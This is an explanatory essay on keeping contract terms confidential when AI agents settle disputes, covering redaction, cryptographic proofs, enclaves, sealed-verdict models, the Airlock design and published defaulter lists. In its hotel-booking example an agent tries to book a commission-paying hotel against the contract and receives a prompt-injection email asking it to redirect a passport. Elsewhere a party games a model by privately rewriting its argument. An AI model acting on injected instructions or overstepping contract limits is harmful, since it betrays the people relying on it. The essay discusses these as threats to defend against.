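The most reliable protection is to give the model less to read. The institution could replace the price with "P" and the companies' names with "Buyer" and "Seller". It could also remove the number of late calls, since that number would help a reader work out the volume. The human arbitrator should still check the full contract, in case the redaction removed a clause that mattered.

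### One mistake across 500 customers

Suppose 500 of the supplier's customers bring the same $4,800 claim, and any arbitrator has a one-in-five chance of misreading the clause. If 500 people decided the cases separately, they would get about 100 wrong. A single model that always gave the same answer would get either none or all 500 wrong, with a one-in-five chance of sending $2.4 million to the wrong side. The average number of errors is the same, but the model's identical awards would make the question look easy, whereas conflicting awards from human arbitrators would be a sign that something was unclear.

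The human reviewer is supposed to catch such mistakes, but may not have much time. At $500 an hour, the entire $2,500 would pay for five hours of an arbitrator's time. Gorer also cites behavioral research on automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation even when it is wrong. Asking arbitrators to write down a provisional answer before they open the draft would help, though it would use up some of the time the software saves.

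The written reasons may not help the reviewer much, because a model can give a plausible explanation that has little to do with how it reached its answer. People do this too, but a model is easier to test. If the draft decision is in the supplier's favor and cites a clause that makes the supplier's dashboard the billing record, the institution can delete that clause and run the case again. If the supplier still wins, the clause probably wasn't the real reason.

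When hundreds of customers share a clause, it would be better to have people decide the hard question once. A $20,000 human panel would cost each of 500 customers $40. Software could then apply the ruling to each customer's records in minutes. Every customer would have to agree to be bound by the ruling, preferably in the original contract.

### Whether a court would enforce the award

In April 2026, a Quebec court annulled an arbitration award because of the arbitrator's use of AI. An AI tool had invented every legal citation in the award. Mayer Brown's *Canadian Court Annuls Arbitral Award for Delegation to AI* (2026) calls the case, *ARIHQ v. Santé Québec*, the first of its kind to become public. According to Commercial Litigation Blog, the court reasoned that parties who choose an arbitrator are entitled to have that person decide the case and write the reasons, and that the invented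 citations suggested the arbitrator hadn't exercised independent judgment.

Arbitration Matters' *Québec* notes that the court annulled the award for relying on sources that didn't exist. The court did not object to the use of AI itself. Taylor Wessing (2026) reports that an award can stand if AI played only a minor or secondary part.

The American Arbitration Association's procedure is less open to challenge, because both sides agree in advance to an AI draft and a person signs the award. But if the arbitrator approved the draft unchanged, the losing company could still argue that no person had really decided the case. Abroad, it could argue under the New York Convention that the award was not "made by arbitrators" or that it offends public policy. Gowling WLG notes that French law requires a human arbitrator.

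An award from an AI panel with no human member would be much easier to attack. That may not matter for small deals paid from escrow. The companies could also agree that the model's answer sets the amount due under the contract, much as a published index can set a price. If the loser then didn't pay, the winner would have to sue for breach of contract and couldn't use the convention to enforce the result abroad.

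## Deciding without anyone reading the terms

Every method described so far for settling the labelling dispute gives someone a readable copy of the contract, even if only the company hosting an AI model. Cryptography and sealed hardware can keep most of these parties from reading it, but how well they work depends on the question being decided.

Deciding where to time a call takes judgment, but the rest of the dispute is arithmetic. If ℓ of the n calls were late, the number of full points of shortfall is the largest whole number k for which

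(k + 1) × n ≤ 100 × ℓ

and the credit is 10k% of the bill. The buyer's 72,000 late calls give k = 2, since 7,200,000 lies between three and four times 2,000,000. The supplier's 38,000 give k = 0.

### Proving the credit without showing the contract

A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true and reveals nothing else. Liu and Green (2025) list three properties it needs in *zk-agreements*. An honest prover can convince the checker of any true statement, and a dishonest prover has almost no chance of convincing the checker of a false one. A program that doesn't know the secret could also simulate proofs that look the same as real ones, so a real proof reveals nothing about the secret beyond the truth of the statement.

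Suppose the $24,000 is in escrow, and the companies don't want the escrow holder to learn the price per call. The arbitrator has ruled that the buyer's end counts. The buyer would then prove that it knows a contract, a salt and a log with these properties:

- The contract and the salt produce the published commitment C.
- The log produces the published root R, and the holder of the agreed key has signed R.
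- Of the log's n calls, ℓ took longer than the contract allows, timed where the arbitrator ruled.
- The contract's formula then gives a credit of 20% of the bill.

| Public inputs | Private inputs |
|---|---|
| Commitment C | Contract text, including the price, and its salt |
| Log root R and the signer's public key | The time of every call |
| The ruling on where to measure | Number of calls, n |
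| Credit of 20% | Number of late calls, ℓ |

The escrow holder can check the proof and send the buyer $4,800. The proof can't hide what its conclusion implies, so an escrow holder that knows how the credit works can also infer that between 96% and 97% of calls were on time.

The proof is reliable only if the log is accurate. Suppose the arbitrator had chosen the supplier's end instead, and the supplier's servers had been late on 50,000 calls. The supplier would owe 10%, or $2,400. Before the supplier signs the log, one of its engineers changes 12,000 entries from 230 milliseconds to 190. The altered log has 38,000 late calls, its root has a genuine signature, and the formula gives a credit of zero. The supplier can therefore produce a valid proof that it owes nothing, and no checker could tell it from an honest one.

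Even with honest logs, the companies would be able to produce two valid proofs, one of a 20% credit and one of no credit. Both agents could sign the time of each call as it happens, which would make false entries harder and let them discover a disagreement the same day.

For the June contract, the proof hides the terms only from outsiders, since both companies know them. A proof would be more useful for the promise that no similar customer pays less. The supplier could prove that every comparable contract it had committed to has a price of at least $0.012, without showing the buyer any of them. To guard against a hidden rebate, the supplier could also be required to prove that the contracts add up to a total signed by its bank. In the earlier example, the five similar customers paid $130,150 in June. If the supplier left out customer C's rebate, its contracts would add up to $132,050, and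 the proof would fail. The proof would still miss a rebate paid from another account.

### What a proof costs

Liu and Green's design is the closest to the labelling case. The companies translate their contract into code, sign it and publish a commitment on a blockchain. An evaluator later feeds the performance data to a program, which calculates how fully the supplier complied. If the result is 80%, a blockchain program pays the supplier 80% of the money and returns the rest to the buyer. The $24,000 total is public, as in the ERC-8183 escrow.

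On a laptop, Liu and Green produced the settlement proof in 2.18 seconds and checked it in 0.26 seconds. But the steps they list prove only that the contract is among those registered on the blockchain. Those steps don't recalculate the 80%, so the companies have to trust the protected hardware that produced it. In their sample rental agreement, a dispute over the deposit still goes to an arbitrator.

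Proving the count itself takes much more work. The buyer could use a zero-knowledge virtual machine, which runs an ordinary program and proves that it ran correctly. *Unaligned Incentives* (2025) explains that the machine records the run as a table with one row for each processor cycle and proves that each row follows from the one before. The work therefore grows with the number of cycles. *zkStruDul* (2025) adds that the proof can hide which path the program took, but the prover may then have to do the work for every path the program could have taken.

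In *Verifiable, Privacy-Preserving and Collaborative Multi-Objective Optimization with NSGA-II on Blockchain* (2026), one proof for a program of about 9.4 million cycles took 1,947.8 seconds to produce and less than 3 milliseconds to check. If hashing and checking each labelling call took 500 cycles, which is only a guess, the June log would need a billion cycles. At the same speed, the proof would take about 57 hours to produce. *Towards Cost-Effective ZK-Rollups* (2025) prices a machine with eight graphics processors at $1,000 a month, so the proof might cost around $80 in rented hardware.

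That is acceptable for a $4,800 claim, though a spreadsheet would do the same arithmetic in seconds. *Confidentiality-Preserving Verifiable Business Processes through Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2025) found that producing the proof took 99.6% of the running time in a test on business processes.

The companies could make the work easier by proving each night's 67,000 calls separately, in about two hours, and having each proof confirm the previous one. Recording times in whole milliseconds would also help, because calculations with fractions can be slow to prove. In the optimization study's test on a share portfolio, such calculations took 17% of the ordinary running time but 74% of the cycles in the virtual machine.

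### Computing on both companies' secrets

The companies may want to compare their logs without exchanging them. Multi-party computation lets several parties calculate a result from their private data while revealing only the result. Shumailov, Ramage and colleagues (2025), in *Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference*, describe the usual method for two parties, called a garbled circuit:

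1. The supplier writes the calculation as a network of simple logical steps and encrypts the table of possible results for each step.
2. It sends the buyer the encrypted network and its own encrypted data.
3. The buyer obtains the keys that match its data, by a method that doesn't show the supplier which keys it took.
4. The buyer works through the network and obtains an encrypted answer, which it can read with a final key from the supplier.

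The answer could be 34,000, the number of calls on which the logs disagree. Neither company would have to reveal any other business details in its logs, though either could still enter false times.

Hawk, which Ahmed Kosba and colleagues published in 2016, was an early design for running private contracts on a public blockchain. Users send encrypted data and money to a contract, and a manager decrypts the data and works out who gets paid. A zero-knowledge proof lets the blockchain check the manager's calculation, so a dishonest manager can't change the result. But the manager sees everyone's data and has to keep it secret, so using Hawk in the labelling case would add another reader.

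These methods suit counting much better than interpretation. A language model can interpret a clause, but running one under cryptographic protection takes hundreds of seconds per token (a word or part of a word), as Duddu and He (2026) note in *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations*. At 200 seconds per token, a 500-token ruling would take more than a day.

### What a secure enclave can and can't protect

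A secure enclave is much faster because it works on readable data, which it is meant to hide from the machine's owner and other software. Before the companies send the contract, they need evidence that the enclave is real and running the program they agreed on. Getting this evidence from a distance is called remote attestation.

The companies send the enclave a fresh random number. The enclave hashes its program and uses a key protected by the hardware to sign the hash together with the number. The companies then check four things:

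- The signature traces back to the hardware maker, so a genuine enclave produced it.
- The hash matches the program that both companies reviewed.
- The random number is the one they just sent, so nobody has replayed an old answer.
- The key they are about to use to encrypt the contract belongs to that enclave. Otherwise, the machine's owner could forward a genuine answer along with its own key and read everything.

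The parties still have to trust the enclave's maker, since anyone with its signing keys could vouch for a fake enclave. They also have to trust whoever reviewed the program, because attestation identifies the code but doesn't show that it is free of mistakes. An attacker may learn something without opening the enclave, for instance by measuring its running time or power use. Duddu and He exclude such attacks from their security claims.

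Researchers with physical access to servers have broken protections of this kind, and Intel and AMD have responded that their enclaves are not designed to stop such attacks. The labelling companies should therefore not use a machine in the supplier's or the buyer's office. A large data center that neither controls would be safer, though its staff could still get to the hardware.

### A sealed model that gives only a verdict

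Shumailov and colleagues suggest using a language model as the trusted third party. The participants agree in advance on the model, the prompt, the input format and the permitted answers. In one example, a regulator wants to know whether a company stores personal data unsafely. The model has access to the company's code and database but can output only YES or NO.

The labelling companies could put the contract and their arguments into an enclave and ask a model inside it where the contract requires them to time calls. The model could answer only "buyer", "supplier" or "unclear", and "unclear" would send the case to a person. Even if someone manipulated the model, a single answer chosen from those three could reveal very little of the contract.

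Shumailov and colleagues make three main assumptions:

- The model keeps nothing from one case to the next.
- The surrounding system strictly controls what goes in and out, and the participants can verify this.
- The model is trustworthy and capable enough for the task.

They acknowledge that current technology only partly meets these conditions. They also acknowledge that their guarantees are weaker than cryptography's, because nobody can define an open-ended question precisely enough to prove that an answer is right.

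In their own experiment, they gave Gemini 1.5 Flash a thousand small networks with each point marked in one of three colors, and asked whether any two connected points had the same color. It was right only 35% of the time. It was usually right when it approved a coloring, but it approved only 14% of the correct ones. It did better at writing code to check the colors. Today's models are far more capable, but it still makes sense to have the model interpret the clause and a program count the calls.

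For full attestation, the participants need to know the model's weights, the numbers that determine its responses, which largely limits them to open models. But the supplier could then run the same model privately and rewrite its argument until the model ruled in its favor. The companies could reduce this risk by committing to their arguments before drawing the model at random from an agreed list. An arguably simpler safeguard is to limit each side to a short statement of facts, which leaves less room to manipulate the model.

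If the model gives only a one-word verdict, the loser can't tell whether it missed a clause. Reasons would make that easier to check, but they could reveal the price. Duddu and He found that models in enclaves can still leak secrets through their answers, so they trained a model not to repeat sensitive text and added a monitor that rewrites answers that reveal it in other words. In their tests, little leaked, and the model's performance on other tasks fell by less than six percentage points. But if a sensitive exception in the contract decided the case, the rewritten explanation might omit it, leaving the loser unable to challenge it.

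### Bargaining inside an enclave

Before asking for a verdict, the companies' agents could try to settle inside the enclave. *NDAI Agreements* (Stephenson, Miller and colleagues, 2025) studies a similar problem, in which an inventor has to reveal an idea to sell it, but an investor who has seen it may take it without paying. The inventor's agent shows the idea to the investor's agent inside an enclave. If they agree on a price, the investor receives the idea and pays the inventor. Otherwise, the enclave deletes everything.

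Suppose the invention is worth $100,000 with the investor's help and $40,000 without it. Without protection, the inventor reveals nothing and keeps the $40,000. Inside the enclave, the agents divide the extra $60,000 equally, so the investor pays $70,000 and gains $30,000. More generally, if the inventor alone can obtain a fraction α of the full value, the price is (1 + α)/2 of that value. Stephenson and colleagues prove that full disclosure at this price is the only equilibrium, provided the agents faithfully represent their owners and the secret isn't worth more than the enclaves can protect.

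To estimate that limit, they divide the secret among enclaves from different providers, so that k of them would have to collude to steal it. If p is the chance of detecting each breach and C is the penalty, their formula for the highest value they can protect is

k × C × (1 − (1 − p)ᵏ) / (1 − p)ᵏ

With three colluders, a 50% chance of detection and a $1 million penalty, this gives a limit of $21 million. But the derivation contains a mistake. It starts from the chance of detecting all the breaches, while the final formula uses the chance of detecting at least one. Using the chance of detecting all of them would give a limit of only about $430,000. Either limit is ample for the June contract, but the difference could matter for a supplier's entire customer list.

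The agents don't have to be perfect. A spending limit restricts how much the investor's agent can overpay, and a minimum price lets the inventor's agent refuse a bad offer. In one example, with a spending limit, the investor could still expect to profit with errors about 50% larger than it could tolerate without one.

In the labelling case, the supplier's agent could show its server logs to the buyer's agent without handing them to the buyer. The agents might settle on a $2,000 credit and release only that number. *Security awareness in LLM agents* (2026) describes the same release rule, under which the agents' owners receive the final agreement if there is one, and otherwise no transcript leaves the enclave. Failed talks therefore wouldn't give either side new evidence for the arbitration.

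Stephenson and colleagues prefer this to proving selected facts about a secret, because the buyer may not know what to ask. In their example, a buyer wants something that can lift 10,000 pounds, expects a forklift and gets an elephant. Proving something about a single clause of a contract has the same weakness as revealing only that clause.

### Proof-Carrying Contracts

Some breaches are easier to prevent than to judge. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) requires an agent to prove that an action will comply with the contract before taking it. The agent works inside a program called the Airlock, which controls its access to payments, documents and other tools. The agent submits a mathematical proof with each request to use a tool, and the Airlock carries out the action only if the proof is correct. Both sides use remote attestation to check the Airlock before they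 sign.

Their main example is a family's agent that hires a travel agency's agent to arrange a three-night trip and obtain a visa. The contract sets these conditions:

- The trip costs no more than €2,000, including fees.
- Only the consulate receives the passport.
- Every hotel has a rating of at least 7 out of 10.
- The agency gets €300 from escrow once it has booked all three nights and the consulate has granted the visa.
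- The family gets the €300 back if the consulate refuses the visa or 30 days pass.

No formula can determine whether a hotel is good, so the parties choose an "expert" when they sign. Here the expert is a particular AI model with a fixed prompt. It rates hotels from photos and reviews, and its answer counts as the truth for the contract.

The travel agency's agent first tries to book the Hotel Belvedere, which pays the agency a commission. The Airlock rejects the request because the hotel has no rating. The agent asks the expert, which rates the hotel 5. Asking again doesn't help, because the Airlock has recorded the answer and returns it whenever the evidence is the same. The agent then finds a hotel with a rating of 8 and books the first night for €900. Later, the agent receives a malicious email with instructions to send the passport to a different address. The Airlock rejects that request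 too, without needing to recognize the email as an attack.

The Airlock itself writes the statement that the agent must prove, so the agent can't substitute an easier one. Roughly, the statement is:

*For every situation consistent with what the agent can see and with the contract so far, the action is possible, and everything it could lead to satisfies the contract.*

For a payment, this usually requires only simple addition. After committing €900, the agent can prove that another €500 keeps the total under €2,000, but not that another €1,150 does. It can spend €900 on one night and €500 on each of the others, which a simpler rule of €600 a night would forbid. The proof also has to cover changes that could happen while the Airlock checks it.

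Ciliberto and colleagues prove that the contract's conditions hold at every moment from its start until it closes, whatever requests the agent makes. They also prove that a standard contract can end in only one of three ways: it never starts, the agency is paid after meeting the goal, or the Airlock ends it for an agreed reason such as the deadline. They have checked their proofs with the proof assistant Lean. The guarantees depend on seven assumptions:

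| Assumption | How it could fail in practice |
|---|---|
| The proof checker accepts only correct proofs | A bug lets a false proof through |
| The descriptions of the tools cover everything the tools can do | A booking adds a fee that the description omits |
| The contract starts in a permitted state, and the Airlock's own actions keep it there | The Airlock waits too long to close the contract before the deadline |
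| The Airlock runs as specified | Someone changes the payment after the proof check |
| The records match the world | The hotel cancels a room that the records still show as booked |
| The written conditions protect what the parties care about | The contract requires a flight and a hotel but not matching dates |
| The agent can't act outside the Airlock | The agent has another copy of the passport |

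The theorem about the written conditions needs only the assumptions about the checker, the tools, the start and the Airlock. Protecting the family's real money and passport also requires accurate records and well-chosen conditions. Because the agent is isolated, the result holds for any agent, even a malicious one. The agent may still fail to finish the job, since proving that a safe action is safe may be too hard to do in time. Ciliberto and colleagues haven't yet tested how often that would happen in real use.

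Response times don't fit this design well, because a network fault could delay any call, so the supplier can't prove in advance that the next one will return within 200 milliseconds. The price promise fits better. The supplier's sales agent would have to prove that each new contract or rebate keeps every similar customer at $0.012 or more, so the Airlock would reject customer C's $1,900 rebate before it took effect. But a salesperson could still offer the rebate by phone, which is the same failure as when the agent has a second copy of the passport.

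The Airlock keeps a log that it can add to but not rewrite. The log contains readings of the contract's state, such as bookings and money committed, and every accepted request with its proof. Both parties can read it, so the family would see that the Belvedere got a 5 and that the agent booked another hotel for €900. It wouldn't see the agent's reasoning about the commission. The log also leaves out rejected requests, so the family wouldn't see the failed attempts to book the Belvedere. An arbitrator looking for signs of bad faith would probably want to see those attempts too.

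If the Airlock enforced the price promise, its readings would include other customers' prices, and the buyer could read them in a shared log. The labelling companies would have to limit the buyer's access or record only commitments to the prices.

The Airlock could just as reliably enforce a harmful agreement, such as one between two competitors to limit their output, and the competitors wouldn't need a consultancy like AC-Treuhand to check that they were complying. Ciliberto and colleagues recognize that binding commitments can support harmful coordination, and suggest requiring extra approval or disclosure for some contracts. Someone would then have to read those contracts before they took effect.

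### Which clauses still need a human reader

| Clause or question | Suitable method | Main remaining risk |
|---|---|---|
| Credit due, once the place to measure is settled | Zero-knowledge proof | False logs |
| How far two private logs differ | Multi-party computation | False entries by either side |
| No similar customer pays less, with prices in a standard form | Zero-knowledge proof that includes bank totals | Rebates paid some other way |
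| No similar customer pays less, with rebates described in ordinary language | Sealed model with a yes-or-no answer | Missing documents or a misreading |
| Spending limits, approved recipients, payment on completion | Proof-Carrying Contract | Actions outside the Airlock |
| What "return" means, in a small claim | Sealed model, with "unclear" as a permitted answer | A wrong verdict without reasons |

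A person should read the relevant terms if the sealed model answers "unclear", or if the answer will affect many other contracts. A person is also needed if the agreement might be illegal, or if forgery is suspected and someone has to question engineers and inspect the servers.

If a human arbitrator rules once on a clause that hundreds of customers share, a program can work out each customer's credit while their prices and volumes stay sealed.

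## What can be published after the decision

Sealed terms and a private award protect the supplier and the buyer, but they leave other companies' agents unable to tell whether the supplier keeps its contracts. An arbitration institution can help by publishing an outcome record, a short entry on how a case ended. Suppose the supplier loses the dispute over response times and pays the $4,800 promptly. The institution could publish any of the following:

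| What the institution publishes | Entry for this case | What another agent learns | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | None | Nothing | A supplier can ignore an award and keep its other customers |
| Unpaid awards only | None | The supplier has no unpaid awards | Nothing about the quality of service |
| Win or loss | "Supplier lost" | An arbitrator has ruled against the supplier | An honest disagreement looks like cheating |
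| Graded score | "20% credit" | How far the supplier fell short | Rivals may be able to work out the price |
| Redacted reasons | Where to measure response times if the contract doesn't say | How arbitrators read the clause | Details may identify the companies |

Publishing only unpaid awards reveals the least while still giving the loser a strong reason to pay. Diamond dealers used this method long before software agents existed.

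### Secret awards and public defaults

*Opting Out of the Legal System* (Bernstein, 1992) describes the New York Diamond Dealers Club, whose 2,000 members had to bring their diamond disputes with one another to the club's arbitrators instead of a court. The arbitrators announced their decision but made no findings of fact and gave no reasons.

The club kept the entire case secret if the loser paid promptly. If the loser had not complied within 10 working days, the club posted the loser's name and picture in its rooms and told every other diamond exchange in a worldwide federation of twenty. Most dealers often traded abroad, so this could put a dealer out of business almost at once.

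Bernstein explains that if the club published the amount of every award, it would mislead dealers, because someone who owed a large sum after an honest misunderstanding would look worse than someone who owed a small sum for theft. To correct that impression, the club would have to publish the facts of each case. Members would then want rules of evidence and more access to documents, which would slow the arbitrators' decisions. She suggests that dealers may care most about whether a trading partner settles disputes or obeys the arbitrators.

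Both labelling companies can honestly believe their own figures. A supplier that loses the argument over where to measure and then pays has behaved reliably, but one that refuses to pay has broken its promise to accept the arbitrator's decision. Anyone can understand that failure without knowing what "return" meant or how many calls were late.

Secrecy also protects the winner. If other dealers learned of the arbitration, they might think the winner had been unwilling to renegotiate when circumstances changed, and might ask for stricter terms.

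A club with this much power can misuse it. In the early 1980s, the club expelled Martin Rapaport, officially for insulting the trade in the press, but according to Bernstein the real reason was that he published a list of diamond prices. He went to court, settled and rejoined, and dealers came to accept his price list. Bernstein concludes that exclusion works only when it conveys information that the market values, such as a failure to pay. A list of defaulters for AI agents should therefore have one narrow criterion for adding an agent.

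The diamond trade also had social ties that software companies lack. Many dealers were Orthodox Jews, and a rabbinical court could exclude a defaulter from the community. But cotton traders use a similar list across a much more scattered market.

Under the International Cotton Association's *Bylaws and Rules* (2026), a winner can report that the loser hasn't complied with an award. The loser has 14 days to give compelling reasons why it shouldn't be listed, and the directors can then publish its name. If the loser is appealing to the English High Court, the directors can instead tell members that the award is unfulfilled pending the judgment. A member that makes a new contract with a listed company faces an investigation and possible discipline. The rules treat everyone who arbitrates as having consented to this.

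The association also lists companies related to a defaulter if it has evidence of a close relationship or the same controlling person. Those companies get 14 days to respond and can appeal. A list of AI agents would need a similar rule, because a supplier could replace a listed agent in seconds and set up a new company in days. The list should name the principal and any company under the same control, as well as the agent.

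The International Cotton Association's *List of Unfulfilled Awards Part One & Two* (2026) included 654 defaulters on May 11, some of them reported by other cotton associations. The association had added 21 and removed 16 since January. In 2025, it added 54 and removed 22 by mid-November. Many companies evidently stay on the list without paying. The list doesn't show how well the threat of being listed works, because a company that pays in time never appears on it. In *Private Commercial Law in the Cotton Industry*, Bernstein (2001) found that cotton traders widely respected awards and paid them promptly.

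### When a list of unpaid awards is enough

Milgrom, North and Weingast (1990), in *The Role of Institutions in the Revival of Trade*, worked out when such a list can keep traders honest without a government to enforce awards. In their model, traders never meet the same partner twice and know nothing about a new partner's past. Each trader in a pair chooses to be honest or to cheat:

| | Partner is honest | Partner cheats |
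|---|---|---|
| **Trader is honest** | Trader earns 1 | Trader loses β |
| **Trader cheats** | Trader earns α, which is more than 1 | Trader earns 0 |

Cheating costs the victim more than it gains the cheater. But without any records, everyone cheats, because no later partner will know. Milgrom and colleagues therefore add a judge who keeps records. Each deal then has six steps:

1. Each trader can pay Q to ask the judge whether the partner has an unpaid award.
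2. The traders deal honestly or cheat.
3. A cheated trader can complain, at a cost of C, but only after having asked about the partner in step 1.
4. The judge learns the truth and, if the complaint is valid, awards the victim J.
5. The cheater pays the award or refuses. Paying costs the cheater f(J), which is at least J because transferring wealth can be expensive.
6. The judge records the award if it remains unpaid.

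Suppose every trader with a clean record asks about each partner, deals honestly if both records are clean, complains if cheated and pays any award. If either trader has an unpaid award, both "cheat", which here amounts to refusing to trade. Nobody can gain by departing from these rules as long as

(1 − Q) × δ / (1 − δ) ≥ f(J) ≥ the larger of α − 1 and f(C)

Here δ is today's value of a dollar of profit from the next deal. It is close to 1 for a company that trades often. The left side is the value of all future honest deals, after paying for the queries. A cheater that refuses to pay the award loses that value, so it will pay an award that costs it less. The right side requires the award to cost the cheater at least the extra profit from cheating, and to be large enough to make complaining worthwhile.

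The June contract can supply the numbers. If each call costs the supplier $0.008, an honest deal earns it $8,000. If it took the $24,000 and delivered nothing, it would earn $24,000, so α is 3. Suppose that all traders face the same gains, and that a cheated partner loses $24,000. A query costs $80, a complaint costs $2,500, and 10% of whatever a loser gives up is lost in the transfer. Traders value a dollar from the next deal at 90 cents. Then:

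- Future honest deals are worth ($8,000 − $80) × 0.9 / 0.1 = $71,280.
- Cheating earns an extra $24,000 − $8,000 = $16,000.
- An award just large enough to cover the cost of complaining would cost the loser $2,500 / 0.9 = $2,778.

Any award that costs the cheater between $16,000 and $71,280 will deter cheating. The full award of $24,000 costs the supplier $26,667, which it would rather pay than lose its future business, so it has no reason to cheat.

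If traders valued a dollar from the next deal at 60 cents, their future deals would be worth $11,880. No award would work, because one large enough to deter cheating would be too large for a cheater to pay voluntarily. The system works only if traders value that dollar at about 67 cents or more. It therefore works for suppliers that expect to keep trading, but not for a company created for one fraudulent sale.

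When everyone is honest, the only running cost is the $80 query, since nobody has to complain or pay an award. Agents could make the query for almost nothing, but they might still neglect it, so under the model a trader can complain only after checking its partner.

The judge discloses only whether the partner has an unpaid award, with no price, volume or description of the breach. A cheater that has paid therefore looks the same as a trader that never cheated. Medieval fairs could make the query unnecessary by refusing entry to merchants who hadn't paid, and an online marketplace for agents could do the same.

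The labelling arbitrator can't be as certain of who cheated as the judge in Milgrom and colleagues' model, who always finds out. A list of unpaid awards limits the harm from a mistake, because a supplier that wrongly loses $4,800 can pay and stay off the list. A public record of losses would damage the supplier's reputation even if it paid.

The model also covers only one trading center. A supplier that ignored an award from one institution could move to customers who check only another institution's list. The diamond bourses and cotton associations deal with this by sharing their lists.

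The historical evidence is weaker than the mathematics. Milgrom and colleagues based their model partly on the fairs of Champagne in medieval France, but Naked Capitalism's *Medieval Champagne fairs* (2015) reports that the fairs had a dedicated public court and no private judges. The diamond and cotton trades are better examples, although they too operate alongside public courts.

### Bribing the record-keeper

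A dishonest judge could demand a bribe from an honest trader by threatening to report an unpaid award that doesn't exist. Milgrom and colleagues show that this threat can fail even if the victim can't warn anyone.

In their solution, a trader who pays once expects the judge to demand more before every later deal and take all the profit. With no future profits to protect, the trader would cheat the current partner and ignore the award. Refusing the bribe costs the trader only the current deal. Traders therefore refuse, and the judge loses the fee for that deal's query and gains nothing. This works if

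α ≤ 1 + (1 − Q) × (2δ − 1) / (1 − δ)

In the labelling example, the right side is 8.92 and α is 3, so the supplier would refuse. The condition is stricter than the one for honest trade, because a trader who refuses gives up a deal. All three sets of sample figures in the paper satisfy the condition for honest trade but fail this one. In one, cheating earns seven times as much as honesty, while the limit for resisting bribes is about 6.4.

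Stopping a trader with a real unpaid award against it from paying the judge to hide the award is harder. The trader could cheat its next partner for $24,000 and offer the judge part of the money. Milgrom and colleagues identify this problem but don't solve it. A public list would help, because the unpaid winner could check for its award and object if it was missing. A judge who answered each query privately could hide the award more easily.

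### How a payment can reveal the price

Other agents may want to know more than whether a supplier pays its awards, but publishing more can reveal the contract's price. If the institution publishes a 20% credit and the supplier pays $4,800 on a public blockchain, a competitor can work out that the bill was $24,000. If it also knows the call volume, it can work out the price of $0.012 per call, just as it could from a fully published award. Even an estimate within 10% of the true volume would put the price between about $0.0109 and $0.0133.

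The competitor needs the credit, the payment and the volume to work out the private terms, so the simplest protection is not to publish the credit. If the institution has a good reason to publish it, the companies can try to hide the payment instead.

They could do this through net settlement, subtracting the $4,800 from July's bill. If July's volume is still 2,000,000 calls, the payment falls from $24,000 to $19,200, and the reduction is obvious. If the volume rises to 2,300,000, the buyer pays $27,600 − $4,800 = $22,800, and an outsider can't tell how much of the change came from the credit. But outsiders also can't confirm that the supplier paid, so the institution has to rely on the buyer for that information.

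Settling awards in delayed batches hides each payment among many. An escrow company might settle 40 awards at the end of each quarter and publish only the total. This doesn't work if each payment still appears separately on a blockchain, or if a batch is so small that one company can subtract its own award from the total and find the other. Readers also lose the figures for each supplier and have to wait for the total. The institution shouldn't delay notices of unpaid awards, because a defaulter could make hundreds of new contracts before the quarter ended.

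Published totals can be useful even without individual results. The International Centre for Settlement of Investment Disputes, which handles cases between investors and governments, recently published data on outcomes for the first time. According to HSF Kramer's *ICSID caseload statistics* (2025), the data include the difference between the damages parties claimed and those they received. A labelling customer could use similar figures to judge whether a claim was worth filing, but not to choose a supplier.

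Coarse categories give less protection than they seem to. If the institution reports only that the credit was between 10% and 25%, the $4,800 payment implies a price between $0.0096 and $0.024. But a competitor with the supplier's standard template would know that credits come in steps of 10%. Only 10% and 20% fit, so the price must be either $0.024 or $0.012, and anyone who knows the market could guess which. The category also makes a supplier that owed 10% look the same as one that owed 20%.

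The institution could instead add a random error to the published credit. If the typical error (the standard deviation) is five percentage points, the published figure will be more than five points off about a third of the time. A competitor that rounds it to the nearest 10% will still be right about two-thirds of the time. Larger errors would hide the credit better but make it harder to compare suppliers. The institution must draw the error only once, because if it published 25 versions with fresh errors, a reader could average them and reduce the typical error to one point.

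Noise works better for totals than for individual companies. A random error in a list of defaulters would mean wrongly listing an honest supplier or omitting a dishonest one. If the companies added noise to the payment, someone would receive the wrong amount.

A change in a graded score can also reveal the result of a single case. If a supplier's average credit over ten cases is 6%, and the average rises to 7.27% after the eleventh, the new credit was 11 × 7.27 − 10 × 6, or about 20%. Updating the score only once every ten cases would prevent this calculation but leave the score out of date between updates.

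### Publishing the reasoning

Hiding the amount of the credit does little harm to other customers. But if the published decision leaves out how the arbitrator interpreted the clause, every customer with the same clause would have to argue again about where to measure.

The diamond trade had this problem with the Yehuda treatment, a process that made a stone's flaws invisible to the naked eye. A dealer sold a treated stone without disclosing the treatment, and the buyer complained. Bernstein reports that the arbitrators canceled the sale but imposed only a very small fine, because the treatment was so new that a careful dealer wouldn't have known to ask about it. By the end of the case the treatment was well known, and the arbitrators planned to impose much heavier fines in future cases. One of them wanted to write an opinion explaining this. Without it, dealers who heard about the fine through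 gossip could easily think the offense was minor.

Some other bourses published the principles behind new kinds of decisions but left out the names. The labelling arbitrator could publish such a principle in one sentence: "If a contract requires calls to 'return' within a time limit and doesn't say where to measure, the time runs until the response reaches the buyer." Stone's ADRP keeps only a hash of the reasons, so no one could learn this rule from its records.

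The International Chamber of Commerce (ICC) publishes much more. Kluwer Arbitration Blog's *Revised ICC Note to Parties and Tribunals* (2019) describes the ICC's policy for awards made from January 2019. The ICC can publish an entire award two years or more after sending it to the parties, unless they agree on a different delay. Before publication, either party can object or have the names removed or replaced. The ICC's June 2026 guidance still allows it to publish awards.

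The ICC now publishes awards free of charge with the legal search company Jus Mundi. It redacts personal data but keeps the arbitrators' names and the names and cities of the law firms. In a small market, a law firm's name might be enough to identify its client. The facts of a dispute can also help identify the parties. Wolters Kluwer's *Editor's Picks* summarizes a newly published award as a dispute between an Italian buyer and a seller from the United Arab Emirates over undelivered steel coils. Someone in the steel trade might recognize the case from those details.

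For the labelling ruling, the arbitrator should publish the wording of the disputed clause, any other clauses that affected its meaning, and the reasons for the decision. The published version can leave out the companies, law firms, dates, price, volume, late calls and credit. Customers with the same template may still recognize the supplier, but they also need the ruling most. The arbitrator could write this version separately, as with the report on the supplier's other contracts.

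Delaying publication of a ruling by two years makes the old price in it less useful to competitors, but a customer with the same clause in its contract would receive 24 more monthly bills before it could read the ruling. The institution could publish the principle immediately and the longer reasons later. This wouldn't help if the companies had agreed to an award without reasons.

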